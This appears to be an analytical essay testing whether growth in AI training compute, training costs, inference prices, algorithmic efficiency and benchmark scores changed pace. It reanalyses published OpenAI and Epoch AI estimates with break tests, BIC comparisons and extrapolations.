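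OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The estimate came from a single exponential curve fitted to 15 systems. According to a caption quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, and had developers who disclosed enough information to estimate that compute.

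Its main comparison was between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so these two systems alone give almost the same doubling time as the full fit.

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that such fast growth would soon make experiments unaffordable. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Extended to July 2025, the trend reaches about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run at that date, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation was too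 high by a factor of nearly 50,000.

OpenAI's estimate was roughly right for the period it covered. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the calculation in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using 31 systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2 months.

After a recent change in the data, Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 200 times less than the estimate of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP obtained by applying OpenAI's ratio to Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet. With the lower figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months. But AlphaGo Zero then no longer holds the record, because Google's translation system GNMT had already used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. The doubling time from AlexNet to GNMT is 3.5 months.

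The revised figures therefore still show fast growth before 2017, but little of the stall that Lyzhov described. In the older figures, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. In the current table, GPT-3 used 47 times as much as GNMT, a doubling every 8 months.

Epoch AI's table gives no reason for the lower figure. It may leave out the simulated games that produced AlphaGo Zero's training data, and those games used most of its compute.

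### Sevilla and colleagues' three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided them into three groups:

| Group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

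The change around 2010 is too large to be noise. The intervals before and after it are far apart, and the slope on a logarithmic scale rose by a factor of 3.7. The date of the change is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity in the data, and their results barely changed when they started the later era in 2012 instead of 2010. They chose 2010 for historical reasons, since by then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips and a few deep networks were already beating older methods.

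No published test compares a bend in 2010 with smooth acceleration since 1952. Later data are evidence against one kind of smooth curve, hyperbolic growth, under which the pace should have kept rising after 2010. Estimates for the period since then have stayed close together: 4.4 times a year in data up to 2022, 4.1 times in data up to May 2024, and 4.4 times in Epoch AI's current table. An S-shaped transition between two steady rates over several years would fit the data as well as a sudden bend would.

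The claim of a separate large-scale trend is weaker because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, and then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it.

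In any bell-shaped distribution, 22% of values lie that far above the average. Of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022, 20 (24%) did. A single group of models with an ordinary spread would therefore have produced about as many "large-scale" models as the paper found. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models to 32 and the doubling time only to 11.6 months. This shows that the growth rate is robust, but it is little evidence of whether two groups exist. Sevilla and colleagues reported no test of one group against two, and wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction.

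The split could explain why OpenAI's trend ended. Either all models had followed one trend that slowed after 2017, or a new branch of expensive models had split off in 2015 and OpenAI had mixed them with the other models. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because companies had suddenly begun to spend much more on individual models.

Their figures suggest that changes in the sample also contributed. Across all models, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, yet every 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth can be faster in both periods than overall only if the trend line drops between them. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. The mix of systems in the dataset must have changed, because developers did not suddenly cut training compute by that much.

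The large-scale trend ended at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, so models released since then can properly test it. Doubling every 9.9 months, it should have reached 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. By July 2025 it should have reached 1.4 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4 used 36 times that. The trend describes typical large models, so record-holders should lie somewhat above it. But Grok 4 is about 16 times above the trend even with the fastest growth in the 95% interval, so the slow growth of large models between 2016 and 2022 did not last.

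### The slowdown of 2018

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) contains the most thorough break tests on this series. By then Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. It replaced the 0.76 rule with its top-ten definition of a frontier model, which raises the estimated growth rate for large models since 2010 from 3.7 to 5.3 times a year.

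Epoch AI fitted a single exponential, two exponentials that meet, two that need not meet, and a hyperbola. It searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, leaving at least ten AI models on either side, and repeated this on 1,000 resampled datasets. It also measured prediction error by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting each curve to nine tenths of the AI models and predicting the remaining tenth. Epoch AI ran the frontier tests with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because they were so far above everything else in the data it had at the time.

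| Curve | BIC relative to single line, with AlphaGo | Prediction error, with AlphaGo | BIC relative to single line, without | Prediction error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Two lines that meet | −37.9 | 0.63 | −20.9 | 0.51 |
| Two separate lines | −44.2 | 0.60 | −19.2 | 0.54 |
| Hyperbola | +36.7 | 1.02 | +39.1 | 0.76 |

Both versions with a break did better than the single line in every resampled dataset. Lohn (2023), using a different definition of the frontier, had also favoured a slowdown. When Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo systems, it estimated that the change came at the start of 2018, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019, and that training compute has since grown by a factor of 4.2 a year.

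Cross-validation gives weaker evidence for a break. When AlphaGo is excluded, adding a break to a single trend line reduces the prediction error by only 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51. Allowing a jump as well makes the error slightly higher than the single line's.

We can turn Epoch AI's BIC scores into weights for averaging its curves, though Epoch AI did not average them itself. With the AlphaGo systems, the separate lines get 96% of the weight and the joined lines 4%. Without them, the joined lines get 70% and the separate lines 30%. The best fit therefore includes a jump only when these two systems, out of several dozen, are included. The estimated growth after the break ranges from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, depending on the curve and on whether AlphaGo is included.

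The only smooth alternative among the candidates was the hyperbola, which can only speed up, so it was bound to fit a slowing series poorly. Nobody has published a comparison with a curve that slows gradually. The tests therefore show that growth at the frontier was not constant, but they do not show that it changed suddenly in 2018.

Among all 333 notable models, the same search found a change in the opposite direction, with growth speeding up to 5.6 times a year at the best break, in December 2018. A chi-squared test gave the break a p-value of 0.011, but the single line scored better on BIC by 6.2 points. The published scores imply that Epoch AI counted three extra parameters for the break, one for the slope and two for the date. Counting one parameter for the date would cut the single line's lead to 0.4 points, and counting none would put the break ahead by 5.4. The range for the break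 date ran from 2013 to 2023, and Epoch AI reasonably concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

### Could the top-ten rule have caused the slowdown?

Epoch AI suggested that developers before 2018 used far less compute than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. It was not confident in this explanation, and the top-ten rule is another possible one.

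When few models exist, nearly all of them rank in the top ten by training compute. If the ranking starts in 2010, all ten systems from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's current table qualify on release, but only two of the 24 systems from 2018 do. The frontier series therefore includes ordinary models at first and only exceptional ones later. This makes its compute grow faster early on than that of a typical model, and the difference fades once the share of models that qualify stops shrinking.

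The growth rates fit this pattern. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 6.9 times a year at the frontier up to June 2020, but only 3.2 times a year among all notable models. Since about 2018, compute at the frontier has grown 4.2 times a year, close to the long-run rate for all models. Epoch AI got similar results with cutoffs from the top five to the top twenty, but every such cutoff is looser at the start of the series. A simulation could show how much of the slowdown the cutoff rule accounts for, but nobody seems to have run one.

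A series of compute records avoids the loose start, since only one model holds the record at a time. Using published estimates, we took the record at the end of each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted four curves to the logarithm of compute. The table gives each curve's BIC under both estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute, counting a break date as one parameter.

| Curve | AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ | AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10²³ |
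|---|---|---|
| Single line | −17.8 | −8.2 |
| Quadratic | −20.1 | −14.9 |
| Two lines that meet | −21.4 | −18.7 |
| One jump, constant growth | −29.7 | −20.8 |

With the older estimate, the best-fitting pair of joined lines bends at the end of 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero, and growth slows from a factor of 8.1 a year to 2.9. With the current estimate, the bend is at the end of 2015 and growth slows from 7.9 to 3.8. Revising the estimate for one system therefore makes the apparent slowdown two years earlier and milder.

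In both columns, however, the best curve has a constant growth rate and a 24-fold jump in 2014, when the record rose from 2.6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the left-hand column, it grows by a factor of 3.7 a year before and after the jump. This curve still ranks first when the date of the jump counts as three parameters, though only barely in the right-hand column.

The sample is small, and only 13 systems account for the 16 yearly records, so errors persist from year to year. The check can't establish a jump in 2014, but it shows that an early jump is a serious alternative to a slowdown in 2018. Epoch AI's own range for the date of a jump, excluding the AlphaGo systems, is September 2014 to June 2020.

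### Language models catch up

Language models provide the clearest explanation for a break. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the top ten language models, growth slowed to 5.0 times a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3) around mid-2020. A trend with a break outperformed a single line in 98% of resampled datasets.

Language models started with much less training compute than the largest systems in other fields, so their compute could grow faster than the frontier until GPT-3 reached it. This kind of break in the trend is real, but anyone who extrapolated the earlier rate would have mistaken a temporary catch-up for a lasting trend.

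Results for single companies were less clear. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a trend with a jump scored 34 points better on BIC than a single line, but the single line had a lower cross-validation error (1.37 against 1.50). Epoch AI kept the single line, which has training compute growing by a factor of 4.9 a year.

Epoch AI also tested its overall growth estimate by projecting forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. This was not a true forecast, because the growth rate came partly from data that included GPT-4. Using only pre-GPT-3 data, a forecaster would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, which give projections from 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

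Grok 4 is a fairer test because it was released after Epoch AI published its estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is near the lower end of that range.

### Has growth slowed since 2024?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. A recent change would hardly affect this long-run average. If compute had grown by a factor of 5 a year for five years and then only doubled in the sixth, the six-year average would still be 4.3, inside the interval. Shorter windows are too noisy to help much. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year over the previous 27 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

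No known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 would have produced a run of 1.8 to 7.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, at least three times the size of Grok 4's. But 14 months without a new record is not unusual. GNMT's record stood for 19 months and GPT-3's for more than 14, and growth resumed each time.

Companies have also stopped publishing the information needed for estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one undisclosed run, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, the true record was 2.6 times Grok 4's training compute, somewhat below the slower of the two projections.

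Growth in training compute did slow among the best-performing models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

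The largest models kept using more training compute, but they were no longer always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals. The answer for the period since about 2023 therefore depends on whether "frontier" means the models trained with the most compute or the ones that perform best.

Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to reinforcement learning. Until 2024, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they could cut the pre-training needed to reach a given level of performance roughly tenfold. Companies therefore focused on post-training smaller models.

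A shift like this can produce a false break in total compute. Suppose pre-training compute stays at 100 units while post-training compute starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites as one estimate.

| Month | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Neither component's growth rate changes, but the total barely moves for four months and then rises sharply. Such growth could not continue for long. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to catch up with pre-training within about a year, after which total compute would have to grow again for post-training to keep growing. It therefore predicted that training compute would return to something like its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". The public record can't yet confirm this,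 because companies no longer describe the runs that would show it.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide what to count as training compute. When a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The same problem arose with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games, where it may account for a 200-fold difference.

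Total computing capacity is easier to observe than individual runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Capacity grew 3.7 times in 2024 and 4.4 times in 2025, with no sign of a slowdown. These figures cover experiments and serving users as well as training, so they show how much compute OpenAI could have used for a training run, not how much it used.

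Worldwide growth in new chip capacity clearly slowed, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 2023 figure reflects a surge in sales after the release of ChatGPT, so much of the slowdown looks like the end of a one-time jump. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

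### Predicted slowdowns

Forecasters have predicted an end to the growth of training compute since at least 2018. Carey's warning came true almost at once for the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022, Lohn and Musser, writing for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, again extrapolated that trend and predicted a slowdown because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty. Compute was by then already taking longer than 3.4 months to double, but its growth did not slow further. GPT-4 and Grok 4 both stayed close to a trend of 4 to 5 times growth a year.

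More recent predictions are based on specific limits, such as the length of a training run. Epoch AI attributed growth in training compute since 2018 to faster chips (1.4 times a year), more chips (1.7 times) and longer runs (1.5 times). Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, so if it stopped growing and nothing else changed, total growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

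Construction time is another limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost immediately and buy them within about half a year, but needs one to two years for a data centre and four to five for a new chip factory. Every tenfold increase in compute would add about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Companies could put off the slowdown in training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of their chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought training compute might keep growing 5 times a year for another one to two years, so the predicted slowdown is only now due.

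The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* likewise predicted that land, energy and construction would hold back growth. So far, growth in the capacity of the largest data centre has not slowed. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The supply of chips also limits how fast leading companies can increase their compute. They can outgrow the industry only while others still use a large share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the world's total grew only 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for new capacity, their share would double in about 18 months. Once others no longer held a large share, the leading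 companies would have to slow down or the whole industry would have to speed up.

Chip production might support the current growth in training compute until the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that there could be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's level, the largest run would use about 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, close to the central estimate. Fivefold growth would bring it to almost 6 × 10³⁰, just above the top of the range.

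Training data may run short sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could make good use of 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including poor-quality text. Developers can repeat the same data about five times with little loss of benefit, which is one reason the post gives for predicting that compute growth will slow only after 2028.

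## Have training costs, prices and algorithmic efficiency changed pace?

The main studies of training costs, prices and algorithmic efficiency don't establish that any of the three changed pace. Only the efficiency study tested for a change, and its test could have missed anything but a large one. The boldest claim is that the price of a given level of performance fell much faster from 2024, but this depends on which performance levels an analyst includes.

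### The cost of training

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Their main measure adds the value that hardware loses while in use for a training run to the cost of energy. They assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. They also estimated the cost of renting the hardware at cloud prices and of buying it outright.

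| Cost measure | Models | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost, plus energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without Google's TPU chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 |
| Buying the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 |

The cost of a single model depends heavily on the measure used. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million on the main measure, but the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The growth rate changes much less, except when TPUs are left out. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. Changing the assumed depreciation rate or training start date made no significant difference to the growth rate.

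All these checks assume that costs grew at a constant rate. Cottier and colleagues fitted a single exponential to each measure and did not test for a break. Their cost estimate for any one model could also be wrong by a factor of three to five, so only a large break would be detectable in data on 41 models.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. The main measure covers only the final run. For the four models they studied in more detail, staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost. If companies move spending from final runs to experiments, growth in the main measure will slow even if growth in total spending doesn't.

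### The accounting check

Training cost, compute and hardware prices are tied together:

growth in cost = growth in compute / growth in computing per dollar

A break in the compute trend must therefore also appear in cost, in computing per dollar, or in both. If compute growth fell from 8x to 4x a year around 2018 while computing per dollar kept growing 1.4x a year, cost growth would have had to fall from 5.7x to 2.9x a year. Cottier and colleagues' data cover only about two years before 2018, and they did not compare the two periods.

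The long-run averages agree only roughly. Cottier and colleagues assume that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.38 a year. Combined with cost growth of 2.4 times a year, this implies that compute grew 3.3 times a year, less than the 4 to 5 times that Epoch AI measured. Excluding TPUs raises the implied figure to 4.1 times.

Part of the gap may come from the hardware figure, which applies to 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out one-time gains from less precise number formats, which can be large. We calculate from the prices and speeds Cottier and colleagues list for Nvidia's chips that computing per dollar rose by a factor of 3.3 in the 21 months between the P100 and the V100, but only 1.9 in the 26 months between the V100 and the A100. A jump like the first can make compute grow unusually fast while spending grows at its usual rate.

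The check can expose an inconsistent claim, but it can't provide independent evidence of a break. When developers didn't report how long their chips had run, Cottier and colleagues could calculate it from training compute, so the cost series partly repeats the compute series. Differences between samples can also change the growth rate. Based on the increase in training time, Cottier and colleagues expected the cost of buying hardware to grow by a factor of 2 a year, but they found a factor of 2.5 because the two calculations covered different models.

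We can also use the check to extend the cost series beyond 2023. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later. If compute per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.38 a year, Grok 4's training run cost about $470 million on the main measure, compared with about $305 million on the old trend. The difference is well within the error of a single estimate, so Grok 4 is not evidence of a break in the cost trend.

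### The price of a fixed score

Companies usually charge for access to a model by the token. In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. It picked a benchmark and a threshold, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It listed every model that reached the threshold at a new lowest price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices.

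Across six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold, and it took this as a sign of a recent acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, a 200-fold annual fall is only 1.35 times as steep as a 50-fold one.

Epoch AI did not run a break test. It used BIC only to choose between a straight line in the logarithm of price and a straight line in price itself, and neither line can bend. But it published the prices, so we can refit every series that has at least four prices since January 2024. The medians come out close to Epoch AI's, and the results differ sharply by threshold:

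| Performance threshold | Series | Annual fall, all data | Annual fall, since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9- to 18-fold | 3- to 23-fold |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 37- to 75-fold | 25- to 760-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 36- to 250-fold | 195- to 32,000-fold |
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 170- to 880-fold | The same, as all the data are from 2024 onwards |

At the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 levels, the price decline sped up in three series and slowed in three. It also seems to speed up enormously in the GPT-4 Turbo series, but each of those contains only one price from before 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's own $15 per million tokens, which isn't enough to establish an earlier rate of decline.

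A single model can greatly change the estimated rate in such short series. Using all six prices, the price of GPT-4 Turbo's performance on GPQA Diamond fell about 46-fold a year. Without the first price, the estimate rises to about 900-fold a year. If we also remove the last model, Phi 4, it drops to 33-fold.

Prices may also fall fastest soon after a level of performance is first reached. Each series starts with the price of a new record-setting model, which rivals then undercut. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell 300-fold in the two years to December 2023 but only about threefold in the next ten months. If this pattern is common, series that began in 2024 will show faster declines because they are newer, even if price declines in general have not sped up.

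*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covers prices from April 2024 to November 2025, so its data should reflect any acceleration in 2024. The version revised in March 2026 found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the decline was 5.3-fold, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price might not have fallen at all.

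Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Epoch AI had excluded reasoning models for that reason, and found that for other models, price per token and the cost of running a benchmark fell at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI, and they suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast just before their data begin. That would mean the decline in prices later slowed, whereas Epoch AI reported that it sped up.

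How fast prices fell depended on the threshold in their data too. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In the 40% to 60% band, the price dropped suddenly, but prices for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition forced companies to cut their margins, which would be a level shift.

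Other price measures give very different trends. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) followed market tiers from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which are declines of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. The claim that price declines sped up in 2024 therefore fails under a different threshold or price measure.

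### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms are one reason prices fall. To estimate their contribution, Gundlach and colleagues divided the 4.6-fold annual price decline for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond by the 1.43-fold annual improvement in hardware. This gives an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted variants of

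L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data and Y the year. The constants a and b measure how much the error falls each year at a fixed size and amount of data. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(a/α + b/β) years.

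Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications, combining 15 formulas with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. The best formula had an average squared error of 0.0485 in leave-one-out cross-validation. They preferred one with two fewer parameters and an error of 0.0486. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Combining the ten best specifications barely changed the central estimate, which became 7.8 months, but widened the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Efficiency might therefore have improved anywhere from 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year. Cross-validation ruled out some poor formulas but left the growth rate very uncertain.

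Ho and colleagues looked for a break by letting the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, and tried every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after all five cutoffs, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that their method lacked the power to rule out smaller changes. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and a smooth acceleration could also make progress look faster after every cutoff.

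Developers' choices can also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data and understates algorithmic progress; if they use less, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data use was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

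Experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that they may have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, but warns that the two values could differ for many other reasons. This kind of bias could also create a false break in the trend. If the best algorithms first came from small laboratories and later from the companies with the most data, measured progress would slow even if true progress did not.

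### When efficiency depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested algorithmic improvements directly by training small language models with one improvement removed at a time and measuring how much extra compute each model needed. Together, the improvements they tested and others they took from the literature cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of less than 100. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

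Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this to a 352-fold saving at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better balance between model size and data, along with several smaller improvements, raised the total to 3,360-fold. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

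If compute savings depend on scale, the measured growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale.

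A change in the growth rate of compute can therefore look like a change in the pace of algorithmic progress. The 63% figure is based on the assumption that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, which means the advantage over LSTMs grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute grew by a factor of only 2 a year, measured algorithmic progress would fall to about 27% a year (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27), even though the algorithms would be the same.

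Ho and colleagues' data can't settle whether efficiency depends on scale. One of their formulas let α and β change over time, so that the benefit of new algorithms varied with scale. It predicted as well as the formula they chose, with an error of 0.0486. They preferred to keep α and β fixed, partly because the estimated changes were small. The later ECI paper by Ho and colleagues also assumes, in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, that the gain is the same at every scale.

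Combining efficiency measures into a single rate requires deciding how much to trust each one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold annual gain estimated from inference prices. Another of the four includes only gains that don't depend on scale, which total 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year.

Algorithmic progress also might not slow if compute growth did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs, but suggests that developers may have looked for such algorithms because they were scaling up compute. If so, they could respond to slower compute growth by looking for improvements that work at a fixed scale.

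## Did benchmark progress speed up in 2024?

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since spring 2024 than in the two years before, and models released in 2026 have stayed well above the earlier linear trend. The evidence is much weaker on whether the pace changed suddenly and how much of the change came from reasoning models.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first reported the speed-up using data to December 2025. It re-estimated the ECI for 149 models going back to December 2021, accepting models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. Seventeen of the models had set a record, and Epoch fitted these with two straight lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates.

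The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after, a slope ratio of 1.85. The two-piece line had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4.

Epoch also resampled the original data with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the lines to each new dataset. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The two-piece line beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages somewhat overstate the support for the two-piece line, because 17 draws with replacement contain only about 11 different models. Counting the repeats as new evidence favours the line with more parameters.

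Epoch acknowledged that it had compared the two-piece line only with a straight one, and left smooth growth for later.

### Testing the bend again

The published scores are enough to calculate an F statistic. Rearranging the AIC formula gives the ratio of the two squared errors:

S₀/S₁ = exp[((48.8 − 4) − (43.6 − 8))/17] ≈ 1.7

The single line's squared error is therefore about 1.7 times that of the two-piece line. The F-statistic for the change of slope is 9.3 if the break date counts as a fitted parameter and 10.0 if it doesn't. Both are well above the 5% cutoff for a date fixed in advance, which is about 4.7.

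But Epoch chose the date by searching for the best fit. For joined trend lines with a date chosen this way, the large-sample cutoff of Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009) corresponds to an F of about 6.6, but seventeen points are not a large sample. A formula by the statistician Harold Hotelling gives an upper limit on how often the best of many candidate dates would fit this well by chance. Applied to the actual release dates and Epoch's search range, it gives a cutoff of about 9.4, below the F of 10.0, and a p-value of about 0.04.

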